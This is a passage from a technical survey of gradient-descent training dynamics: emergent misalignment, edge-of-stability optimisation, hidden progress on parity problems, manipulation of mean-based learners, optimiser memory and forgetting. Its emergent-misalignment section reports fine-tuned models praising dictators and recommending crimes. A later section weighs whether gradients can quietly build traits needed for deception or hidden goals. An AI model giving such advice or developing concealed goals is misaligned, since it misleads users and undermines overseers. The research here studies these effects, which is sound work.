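To look for side effects in the weights, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, took models trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, and kept only the strongest single direction of change in each weight matrix. Earlier work had found that this direction carries most of the gain in reasoning. Most of the reduced models scored lower on instruction following, general knowledge and safety, so the discarded changes seemed to support abilities outside mathematics. However, the researchers also enlarged the remaining direction to match the size of the full update,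 which may have caused some of the drop in scores.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Training on a narrow task can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, a side effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that they gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the same code was presented as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

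The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in more than one kind of model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

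Nadaf applied the cross-input idea to a model with 14 billion weights. For each test question, Nadaf prepared one misaligned and one aligned answer and defined the *margin* as the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The inner product of the margin's gradient with the first training step predicts how far that step will move the model towards the misaligned answer.

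The first gradient step on insecure code pushed harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version in 69 per cent of 75 groups of test questions. The average difference was only about 7 per cent of the push the two steps shared. Across the groups, the strength of the first push correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change in the margin up to 375 steps later. Most of this correlation arises because some questions' margins move more easily than others, whatever the training data.

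These measurements do not explain why insecure code causes misalignment. By the same measure, after adjusting for step length, a first step on ordinary harmless chat pushed the model more strongly towards misaligned answers than a first step on insecure code did. After training, the models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of samples, and those fine-tuned on the educational version did so in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, so the original contrast between the two datasets did not reappear in the models' answers. The kernel shows that a lesson spreads, but a first-order calculation at the start of training does not reliably predict which lessons will lead to broad misalignment.

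One possible explanation, which Nadaf calls the *inference* account, is that the model treats bad advice as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate, and applies the same picture of that author to every topic. The rival *accumulation* account is that the training happens to change weights that also control unrelated behaviour. To look for a representation of the author, Nadaf gave the original model identical responses, describing the speaker as reckless in one case and cautious in the other. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases was similar across four unrelated subjects.

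Removing this pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the untouched model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. Spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects also increased broad misalignment, as the inference account predicts. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The results support a shared representation, but they do not show that broad misalignment can be separated from the narrow learning that causes it.

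Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also find that the model's state before fine-tuning matters, since its internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterward. They also varied the training schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad damage, but found no strong example. This is some evidence that the damage is not just a result of the particular path the weights took during training, though they tried only a limited set of schedules.

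The size of the emergent misalignment effect remains uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but calls its explanation contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

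### Steps that raise the loss

The argument that a gradient step is the best small step uses a linear approximation to the loss. For a larger step, the curvature of the loss matters too. If g is the gradient and S is the curvature in its direction, then

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖² + ½η²S‖g‖².

The step lowers the loss only if the curvature S is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. On the loss ½Sx², each step then multiplies x by 1 − 0.1S. The sign of x flips at every step whether S is 19 or 21, but its magnitude shrinks by 10 per cent per step at 19 and grows by 10 per cent at 21. A teacher who misjudges the learning rate can overshoot the target in the same way.

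Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found, in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, that successful training usually doesn't stay below this limit. They trained networks using all the data for each step and measured the *sharpness*, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there. From that point the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

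In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a small network learned to classify 5,000 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit on sharpness at 200. After the sharpness crossed that limit, the weights swung back and forth in the most curved direction, further each time, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later before it began falling again. A small enough learning rate avoided the swings, but in one comparison training then took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. On a larger image network, the sharpness would have reached about 2,228 under infinitely small steps, so the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009 to keep the sharpness from ever crossing the limit.

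The swings eventually stop growing because they also change the curvature. Take the loss ½sx², where both s and x are weights, so that s is the curvature in the direction of x. The gradient with respect to s is ½x², so gradient descent lowers s whenever x is not zero, and lowers it faster when the swings are large. With s = 21, x = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the loss starts at 10.5 and rises for 10 steps to about 33. By then s has fallen below 20, so the swings begin to shrink. The loss drops below its starting value after 19 steps and then approaches zero.

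In real networks, other parts of the gradient tend to raise the sharpness again, so it hovers near the limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives an equation for the smooth path that remains after averaging out the swings. The loss along this path falls steadily, while the measured loss also includes a changing contribution from the swings. The derivation is informal, but its predictions closely matched long training runs on several kinds of network.

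Later papers refine this description. *Rod Flow* (2026) distinguishes a steady descent, a turbulent transition and a final phase in which the sharpness stays at the limit and the size of the gradient varies smoothly. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the limit from a quantity defined on pairs of successive weights, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds a correction for other optimisers. Most practical training uses small batches. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness does not settle at any particular value in this case. The learning rate and batch size still affect it strongly.

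In *Stepping on the Edge*, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when every step is chosen to lower the loss immediately. One of their rules set the learning rate at each step to minimise a quadratic approximation of the loss, and another searched for a rate that lowered the loss sufficiently. Both worked well on linear models. On deep networks trained using all the data at each step, they sometimes did better early on but eventually fell behind a well-chosen constant learning rate. The sharpness kept rising because there were no large swings to hold it down, so the rules chose ever smaller steps. In one run the learning rate fell by a factor of about 1,000.

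The researchers then doubled the step size given by the quadratic rule. For a curvature of 10, the greedy learning rate is 0.1. At the doubled rate of 0.2, the quadratic approximation predicts no reduction in the loss. Yet the doubled steps gave better long-run results than the greedy ones, and could also beat a tuned constant rate. Greedy rules have sometimes worked well with small batches, possibly because the sharpness rises less.

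### Progress that the loss does not show

A step can also contribute to learning without a visible change in the loss. In a *sparse parity* problem, each input is a string of n bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s among k secret positions is odd or even. With 50 bits and 3 secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A learner that guesses two of the three correctly still does no better than chance, so its accuracy doesn't reflect its progress.

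Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, nevertheless found that many kinds of network learn such problems by ordinary gradient descent on small batches. They systematically tested strings of up to 30 bits with up to four secret positions, and also trained networks on some longer strings. In most runs, errors stayed near chance for a long time, then dropped suddenly. Meanwhile, the weights moved steadily farther from their starting values, in a way that distinguished real learning from training on random labels.

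Two results are evidence against the idea that the network spends the long plateau trying solutions at random until one works. Random search should succeed early in some runs, but none did in a million trials of one small problem. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

Barak and colleagues show that the first gradient can already reveal which bits are secret. Write each bit as 1 or −1, so that the label is the product of the secret bits. Consider a single neuron with every weight equal to 1, which outputs the sum of its weighted inputs when this sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Training rewards outputs that agree in sign with the label. This neuron cannot compute the label by itself, but for 5 bits and 2 secret positions, the average gradient step raises the weights of the secret bits by 0.1875η and lowers the other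 three by 0.0625η.

The signal gets weaker as the problem grows. For the neuron in this example, it shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so a learner needs on the order of n^(k−1) examples to distinguish it from noise, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a simplified network trained with infinitely small steps, Barak and colleagues prove that on large problems with three or more secret positions, the error stays at or above 49 per cent for nearly all of training. The weights grow throughout this period. Similarly, in the example with the loss (1 − uv)², both weights grow about sixfold in the first 10 steps while the loss falls by less than 1 per cent.

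In small networks, hidden progress of this kind requires the kernel to change during training. Barak and colleagues prove that no fixed kernel with as few dimensions as these networks have weights can solve all the parity problems with a comfortable margin. The networks succeed because training changes their features. Training a deep network one layer at a time, with each layer optimized separately, can also fail to beat chance on a parity problem that joint training solves. Training can therefore be too greedy in how it divides the problem among layers, even if every update follows a gradient.

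The length of the plateau depends on the update rule as well as on the problem. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that plain gradient descent on parity problems goes a long time without improving on test examples, and that a modified gradient step avoids this.

### What this means for the greedy-step arguments

Ruthenis's argument about hidden goals assumes that every step of gradient descent has to lower the loss immediately. This is false at the edge of stability, and the experiments of Roulet and colleagues suggest that forcing every step to lower the loss often makes training worse. But the argument needs only the weaker assumption that gradient descent never makes a change because it will be useful later, and that still holds. The fall in curvature that ends a rise in the loss comes from the gradient of the current loss, as in the example with s and x. Temporary rises in the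 loss therefore don't allow training to build a complete world model first and attach the right rules to it afterwards.

The parity results are more of a problem for Wheaton's claim that, below some threshold, the gradient does not favour the traits that deception requires. On parity problems, performance can stay at chance while the gradient steadily strengthens the parts of a solution. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that the gradient is zero. The parity results do not show that deception has a similar gradient, since the networks in those experiments were trained throughout on the problem they eventually solved.

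Because weights are shared, a trait may also grow without improving the loss, as a side effect of steps that improve something else. For example, models in the emergent misalignment experiments praised dictators, though nobody had rewarded them for it. Side effects can just as easily weaken a trait, and training that covers many situations will correct the side effects that cause errors in those situations. Side effects are most likely to last on inputs unlike anything in the later training data, because no error there produces a correcting step.

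## Memory: what a gradient learner keeps of its past

A gradient learner keeps no list of its earlier examples, so it needs new errors to correct what it learned from them. Past examples influence it only through the weights and, briefly, through the running averages that many optimisers use. The greedy bandit learner and the mean-based learner keep fuller records of the past, and some of the theory about them depends on those records.

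### Averages, totals and weights

A greedy bandit learner's averages don't depend on the order of its rewards. The sequences 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both average 0.5.

Now suppose a gradient learner estimates the same arm with a constant learning rate of 0.5, starting from 0. The first sequence leaves an estimate of 0.19 and the second leaves 0.75. In general, a reward that arrived k steps before the latest one has a weight of

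η(1 − η)ᵏ,

so its influence fades exponentially.

| Learner | What it stores | Influence of old experience |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy bandit learner | Count and average reward of each arm | Same as that of new experience |
| Mean-based learner | Total payoff of each action, played or not | Same as that of new experience |
| Plain gradient descent | Current weights | Depends on later updates |
| Momentum or Adam | Current weights and one or two running averages for each | Depends on later updates; the averages fade |

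Weighting all past rewards equally helps if the arms never change, because every old reward is still good evidence, but it is a weakness when an opponent can change the payoffs on purpose.

### An opponent who builds up a total

The usual benchmark for such an opponent is the *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn per round by announcing a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, if the learner then played its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under mild conditions an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In some games, the opponent can earn much more against a mean-based learner.

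Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, works through their example, in which the opponent has two actions and the learner has three. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second, and 0.1 stands for a small positive number.

| Opponent's action | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

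The opponent wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but no fixed strategy achieves this profitably. If the opponent plays Up less than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent gets −2. If it plays Up between 50 and about 91 per cent of the time, the learner prefers Right, but the opponent's average payoff is at most 0. Above 91 per cent, the learner prefers Left, and the opponent gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

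Suppose instead that the opponent plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

Mid is the best response to Down from round 501 onwards, but it starts the second half with a total of -500 points and needs all 500 rounds to get back to zero. Left loses its small lead in 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right for the remaining 450. The opponent earns 2 in each of those 450 rounds, for an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

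The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no regret by the ordinary measure. Low regret therefore doesn't protect a learner from this kind of manipulation.

As Deng and colleagues point out, the opponent essentially needs only the totals, or just the differences between them, to predict a mean-based learner's next action. Finding the best plan can be much harder. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, study *multiplicative weights*, a standard mean-based method that gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of the learning rate times its total payoff. They prove that no efficient algorithm can find a near-optimal plan against it in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses games whose number of actions grows with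 the number of rounds, so it does not show that planning is hard in a game as small as this one.

In some games, an opponent can gain little against the learner. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) considers a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent's best plan is to repeat one fixed strategy, and its total gain above the value of the game is at most log(m)/η, where m is the learner's number of actions and η is its learning rate. With three actions and a learning rate of 0.01, that limit is about 110 units, however long the game lasts.

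### Why separate accounts help

*Swap regret* detects losses that ordinary regret misses. For each action, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best replacement in all the rounds where it played that action. In the example, replacing Right with Mid would have earned 1 more in each of 450 rounds, so the swap regret is 450.

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent cannot earn meaningfully more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a learner can suffer a swap regret of R, an opponent in some game can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg total. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) notes that low swap regret is therefore necessary and sufficient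 for resisting manipulation in all games of this kind. Games in which the learner has private information require stronger conditions.

Hartline describes a standard way to build such a learner. It runs one ordinary learner for each action, and each receives the round's payoffs multiplied by the current probability of its own action. It then combines their recommendations into one set of probabilities. With three actions, the learner keeps nine totals instead of three.

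In the example, the account for Right is almost empty when the learner first moves there. Every new entry comes from a round in which the opponent plays Down, where Mid earns 1 and Right earns 0. The learner soon switches to Mid, and the opponent starts losing 2 per round. The old deficit of 500 remains in the account for Left.

Deng and colleagues' example needs its third action because, with only two actions, a learner with low ordinary regret automatically has low swap regret. The learner could replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both at once, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains.

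### Which forms of gradient descent are mean-based

In a repeated game, a gradient learner can adjust the probabilities of its actions directly. After a step, the numbers may be negative or fail to add up to 1, so the learner replaces them with the nearest valid probabilities, an operation called *projection*. If u is the list of payoffs in the latest round, y the current probabilities and Π the projection, there are two common versions:

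agile: y ← Π(y + ηu)

lazy: y ← Π(η × the sum of all payoff lists so far).

*Partially Lazy Gradient Descent for Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) states both rules for losses instead of payoffs. The agile version starts each step from the projected probabilities, so it discards whatever the projection cut off. The lazy version keeps the complete sum and projects only to choose its next move.

Suppose a learner adjusts a single probability, starting at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient is 1 for 500 rounds and then −1. The lazy and agile versions both reach a probability of 1 after 50 rounds, but the lazy learner keeps adding to its stored number, which is 5.5 when the gradient changes sign. It then takes 550 rounds to bring its probability down to 0, while the agile learner takes 100.

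*A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) proves that lazy gradient descent is equivalent to *follow-the-regularised-leader*, which picks the strategy with the best past total after subtracting a penalty. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan point out in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) that this makes lazy gradient descent mean-based, whereas agile gradient descent is not.

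The difference determines whether the opponent gains or loses in the three-action game. With a learning rate of 0.05, both versions play Left with certainty after about 200 rounds of Up. When the opponent switches to Down, the agile learner moves straight from Left to Mid in 20 rounds and never returns to Right, and the opponent ends about 1,080 units down. The lazy learner instead plays Right with certainty for about 410 rounds, and the opponent ends about 780 units up.

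Kumar and colleagues give an example from auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. The best fixed minimum price would earn the seller an average of 1/8 per auction, but the seller instead demands at least 1/4 in the first half of the auctions and 1/8 in the second. Over 10,000 auctions, a buyer who values the item at 0.6 gains 1,750 more in the first half by bidding 1/4 than by bidding 1/8, which never wins. In the second half, bidding 1/8 saves 0.125 each time, but this reduces the lead by only 625, so a mean-based buyer keeps overpaying to the end. Averaged over the buyer's possible valuations, the seller collects at least 1,406, compared with 1,250 from the best fixed price. Kumar and colleagues also describe an agile learner that adjusts soon after the change. They prove that no sequence of minimum prices can raise the seller's average revenue against it noticeably above the fixed-price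 optimum.

A learner that keeps totals of its past can also get this protection. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any learner with low regret has it, including one that uses multiplicative weights, provided that it learns how often to make each bid overall rather than a separate bid for each valuation. The result covers most practical auction formats.

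A short memory does not protect a learner in every game. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) and *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) describe a game where each player has three actions and the Stackelberg value is 1/3. Whenever the agile learner settles on one action, the opponent changes its own. The learner therefore spends nearly all its time moving between actions, and the opponent earns more than 1/3 per round for as long as the game lasts. This happens even though the learner has low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds.

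A restricted guarantee helps explain both results. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* proves that gradient descent has low regret against *symmetric* linear changes to its strategy, such as exchanging two actions for each other throughout the game.

The guarantee in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (2025) rules out the learner playing Right for 450 rounds and never playing Mid, because exchanging the two would have earned 450 more. Unlike full swap regret, the guarantee does not cover one-way replacements, such as changing every Right to Mid while leaving every Mid unchanged.

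Neural networks usually produce probabilities with a softmax rather than projection, so they have no boundary at which to discard the past. Natural policy gradient with exact payoffs follows the same rule as multiplicative weights, so it is mean-based. Plain softmax policy gradient also has a long memory when there are two options. The size of each small step depends only on the current probabilities, so equal and opposite payoffs make the policy retrace its path. If one option earns 1 more than the other for 500 rounds and then 1 less, the policy needs about 500 more rounds to return to even odds. These results apply to tables of scores, and shared weights can change them.

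### Momentum and Adam

Most practical optimisers also remember recent gradients. *Momentum* keeps a velocity v for each weight and updates it with the latest gradient g:

v ← βv + g, θ ← θ − ηv.

With the common value β = 0.9, a gradient's contribution falls to about 1 per cent of its initial value after 44 steps. This memory is much shorter than a mean-based learner's, but long enough to disrupt teaching that ignores it.

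The teacher can bring the one-weight student from 0 to the target of 2 with a single example. With a momentum of 0.9, the student still reaches 2 on the first step. The next gradient is zero, but the velocity is 90 per cent of what it was, so the weight moves another 1.8, to 3.8. If all later gradients were also zero, the weight would approach 20.

A teacher that knows about the momentum can use the drift. It can choose a first example that moves the student by only 0.2, then show inputs of 0, which produce no gradient. The later movements add up to 1.8, and the student comes to rest at 2. The teacher has to know the student's velocity as well as its weights, because two students with identical weights can respond differently to the same example.

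*Adam*, the other common refinement, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large recent gradients take shorter steps relative to those gradients. The usual decay rates are 0.9 for the first average and 0.999 for the second, so an old contribution to the second average takes about 693 steps to halve. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.1 except for a single spike of 10. Once the spike has faded from the first average, the weight's steps are still only about 30 per cent of their normal length, and after 1,000 steps they are about 46 per cent.

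Memory of this kind can act like a change to the loss. When momentum training moves steadily downhill, the older gradients in the velocity come from points further back along the path. Expressing them in terms of the present position gives, to a first approximation, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η/(1 − β) on the altered loss

L + [ηβ / 2(1 − β)²] ‖∇L‖².

The extra term penalises steep regions of the loss. With β = 0.9 it equals 45η‖∇L‖², so at a learning rate of 0.0001 it adds about 9 per cent to a curvature of 10 and 0.9 per cent to a curvature of 1. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) analyse optimisers with memory in this way, as memoryless methods on a modified loss. The approximation fails when the gradient changes abruptly, as it does for the student who overshoots the target.

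### Forgetting and the order of training

Only a network's weights can preserve what it learned thousands of steps earlier; momentum and Adam do not. Later training can change those weights.

Suppose a linear learner with two weights starts from zero and trains with a learning rate of 1. Example A has the features (1, 0) and a correct output of 1. Example B has the features (0.8, 0.6) and a correct output of 0. If the learner sees A and then B, it gets B exactly right, but its output for A falls from 1 to 0.36. If it sees B first, it gets A exactly right but outputs 0.8 for B. Anyone who knows the two examples can tell from the final weights which one came last. The learner forgets the earlier example even though the weights 1 and −4/3 would fit both perfectly.

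Forgotten behaviour can also return without direct training on it. Suppose two old tasks share one weight, and each also has a weight of its own. Their features are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the weights (1, 0, 0) give the correct output of 1 for both. New training sets the shared weight to 0, and both outputs fall to 0. One step on the first old task, with a learning rate of 0.5, restores its output to 1 and also raises the second task's output to 0.5. The second task recovers halfway because both outputs depend on the shared weight, which the step raises to 0.5.

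In language models, the amount of forgetting depends on the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better at similar performance on the new task. They also found that a single quantity determined how much a model forgot. This was the *KL divergence* between the new policy p and the original policy q, measured on the new task:

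KL = Σ p log(p/q).

It is zero if the policies are identical and large if the new policy often gives answers that the original rarely gave.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias of on-policy training toward solutions close to the original policy. The model in the earlier example starts with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 for two correct solutions and 0.6 for wrong answers. Average policy gradient updates change these probabilities to about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, for a KL divergence of 1.02. Supervised training on demonstrations that all use the second solution could change them to 0, 0.99 and 0.01, for a divergence of 2.23. The lowest possible divergence with 1 per cent wrong answers is 0.86, when the two solutions keep their original ratio of three to one. In this simple case, policy gradient training ends near the closest solution but not at it.

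The example also suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the name of the method. If the demonstrations were the original model's own correct answers, supervised training would keep the three-to-one ratio and reach the minimum. An on-policy learner always trains on answers it already gives, which carries some of its past into each update but also limits exploration.

On-policy training reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. Ba and colleagues' Llama model did worse on factual questions after GRPO training on mathematics. Forgetting can also happen within a single task. Most of Chou and Hoang's small transformers that learned the true parity rule under a heavy weight penalty later lost it, although the training data had not changed.

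### What replay restores

*Replay* mixes old examples into new training, so mistakes on them again produce correcting steps. If the learner with examples A and B keeps alternating between them, its output for A at the end of each round rises from 0.36 to 0.59, then 0.74, and reaches 0.99 after ten rounds. Its output for B is correct at the end of every round. The weights approach the solution that fits both examples, and the effect of which one came first fades.

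Ordinary supervised training that passes many times over a shuffled data set has replay built in, so the assumption that old and new experience count equally is roughly right. The assumption fails when later stages of training omit the earlier data. Adding replay then restores old behaviour only where the replayed examples reveal an error. Any effect on other inputs is a side effect of shared weights.

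In reinforcement learning, developers can replay old problems or old answers. Old answers come from an outdated policy, so training on them is no longer on-policy, and on-policy training seems to limit forgetting. Replaying old answers can also make training less effective, as Xu and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and strictly on-policy GRPO suggests. Replaying old problems with newly sampled answers avoids this difficulty but requires generating answers again.

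Complete replay also brings back the weakness of long memory. If an owner retrains a bidding system every night on its whole history, weighting every auction equally, the system will favour the bids with the best past totals. It then behaves much like a mean-based learner, and a seller can exploit it by keeping prices high for a long time before lowering them. If the owner replayed mostly recent auctions, the system would adjust sooner but forget more of what it learned from older ones.
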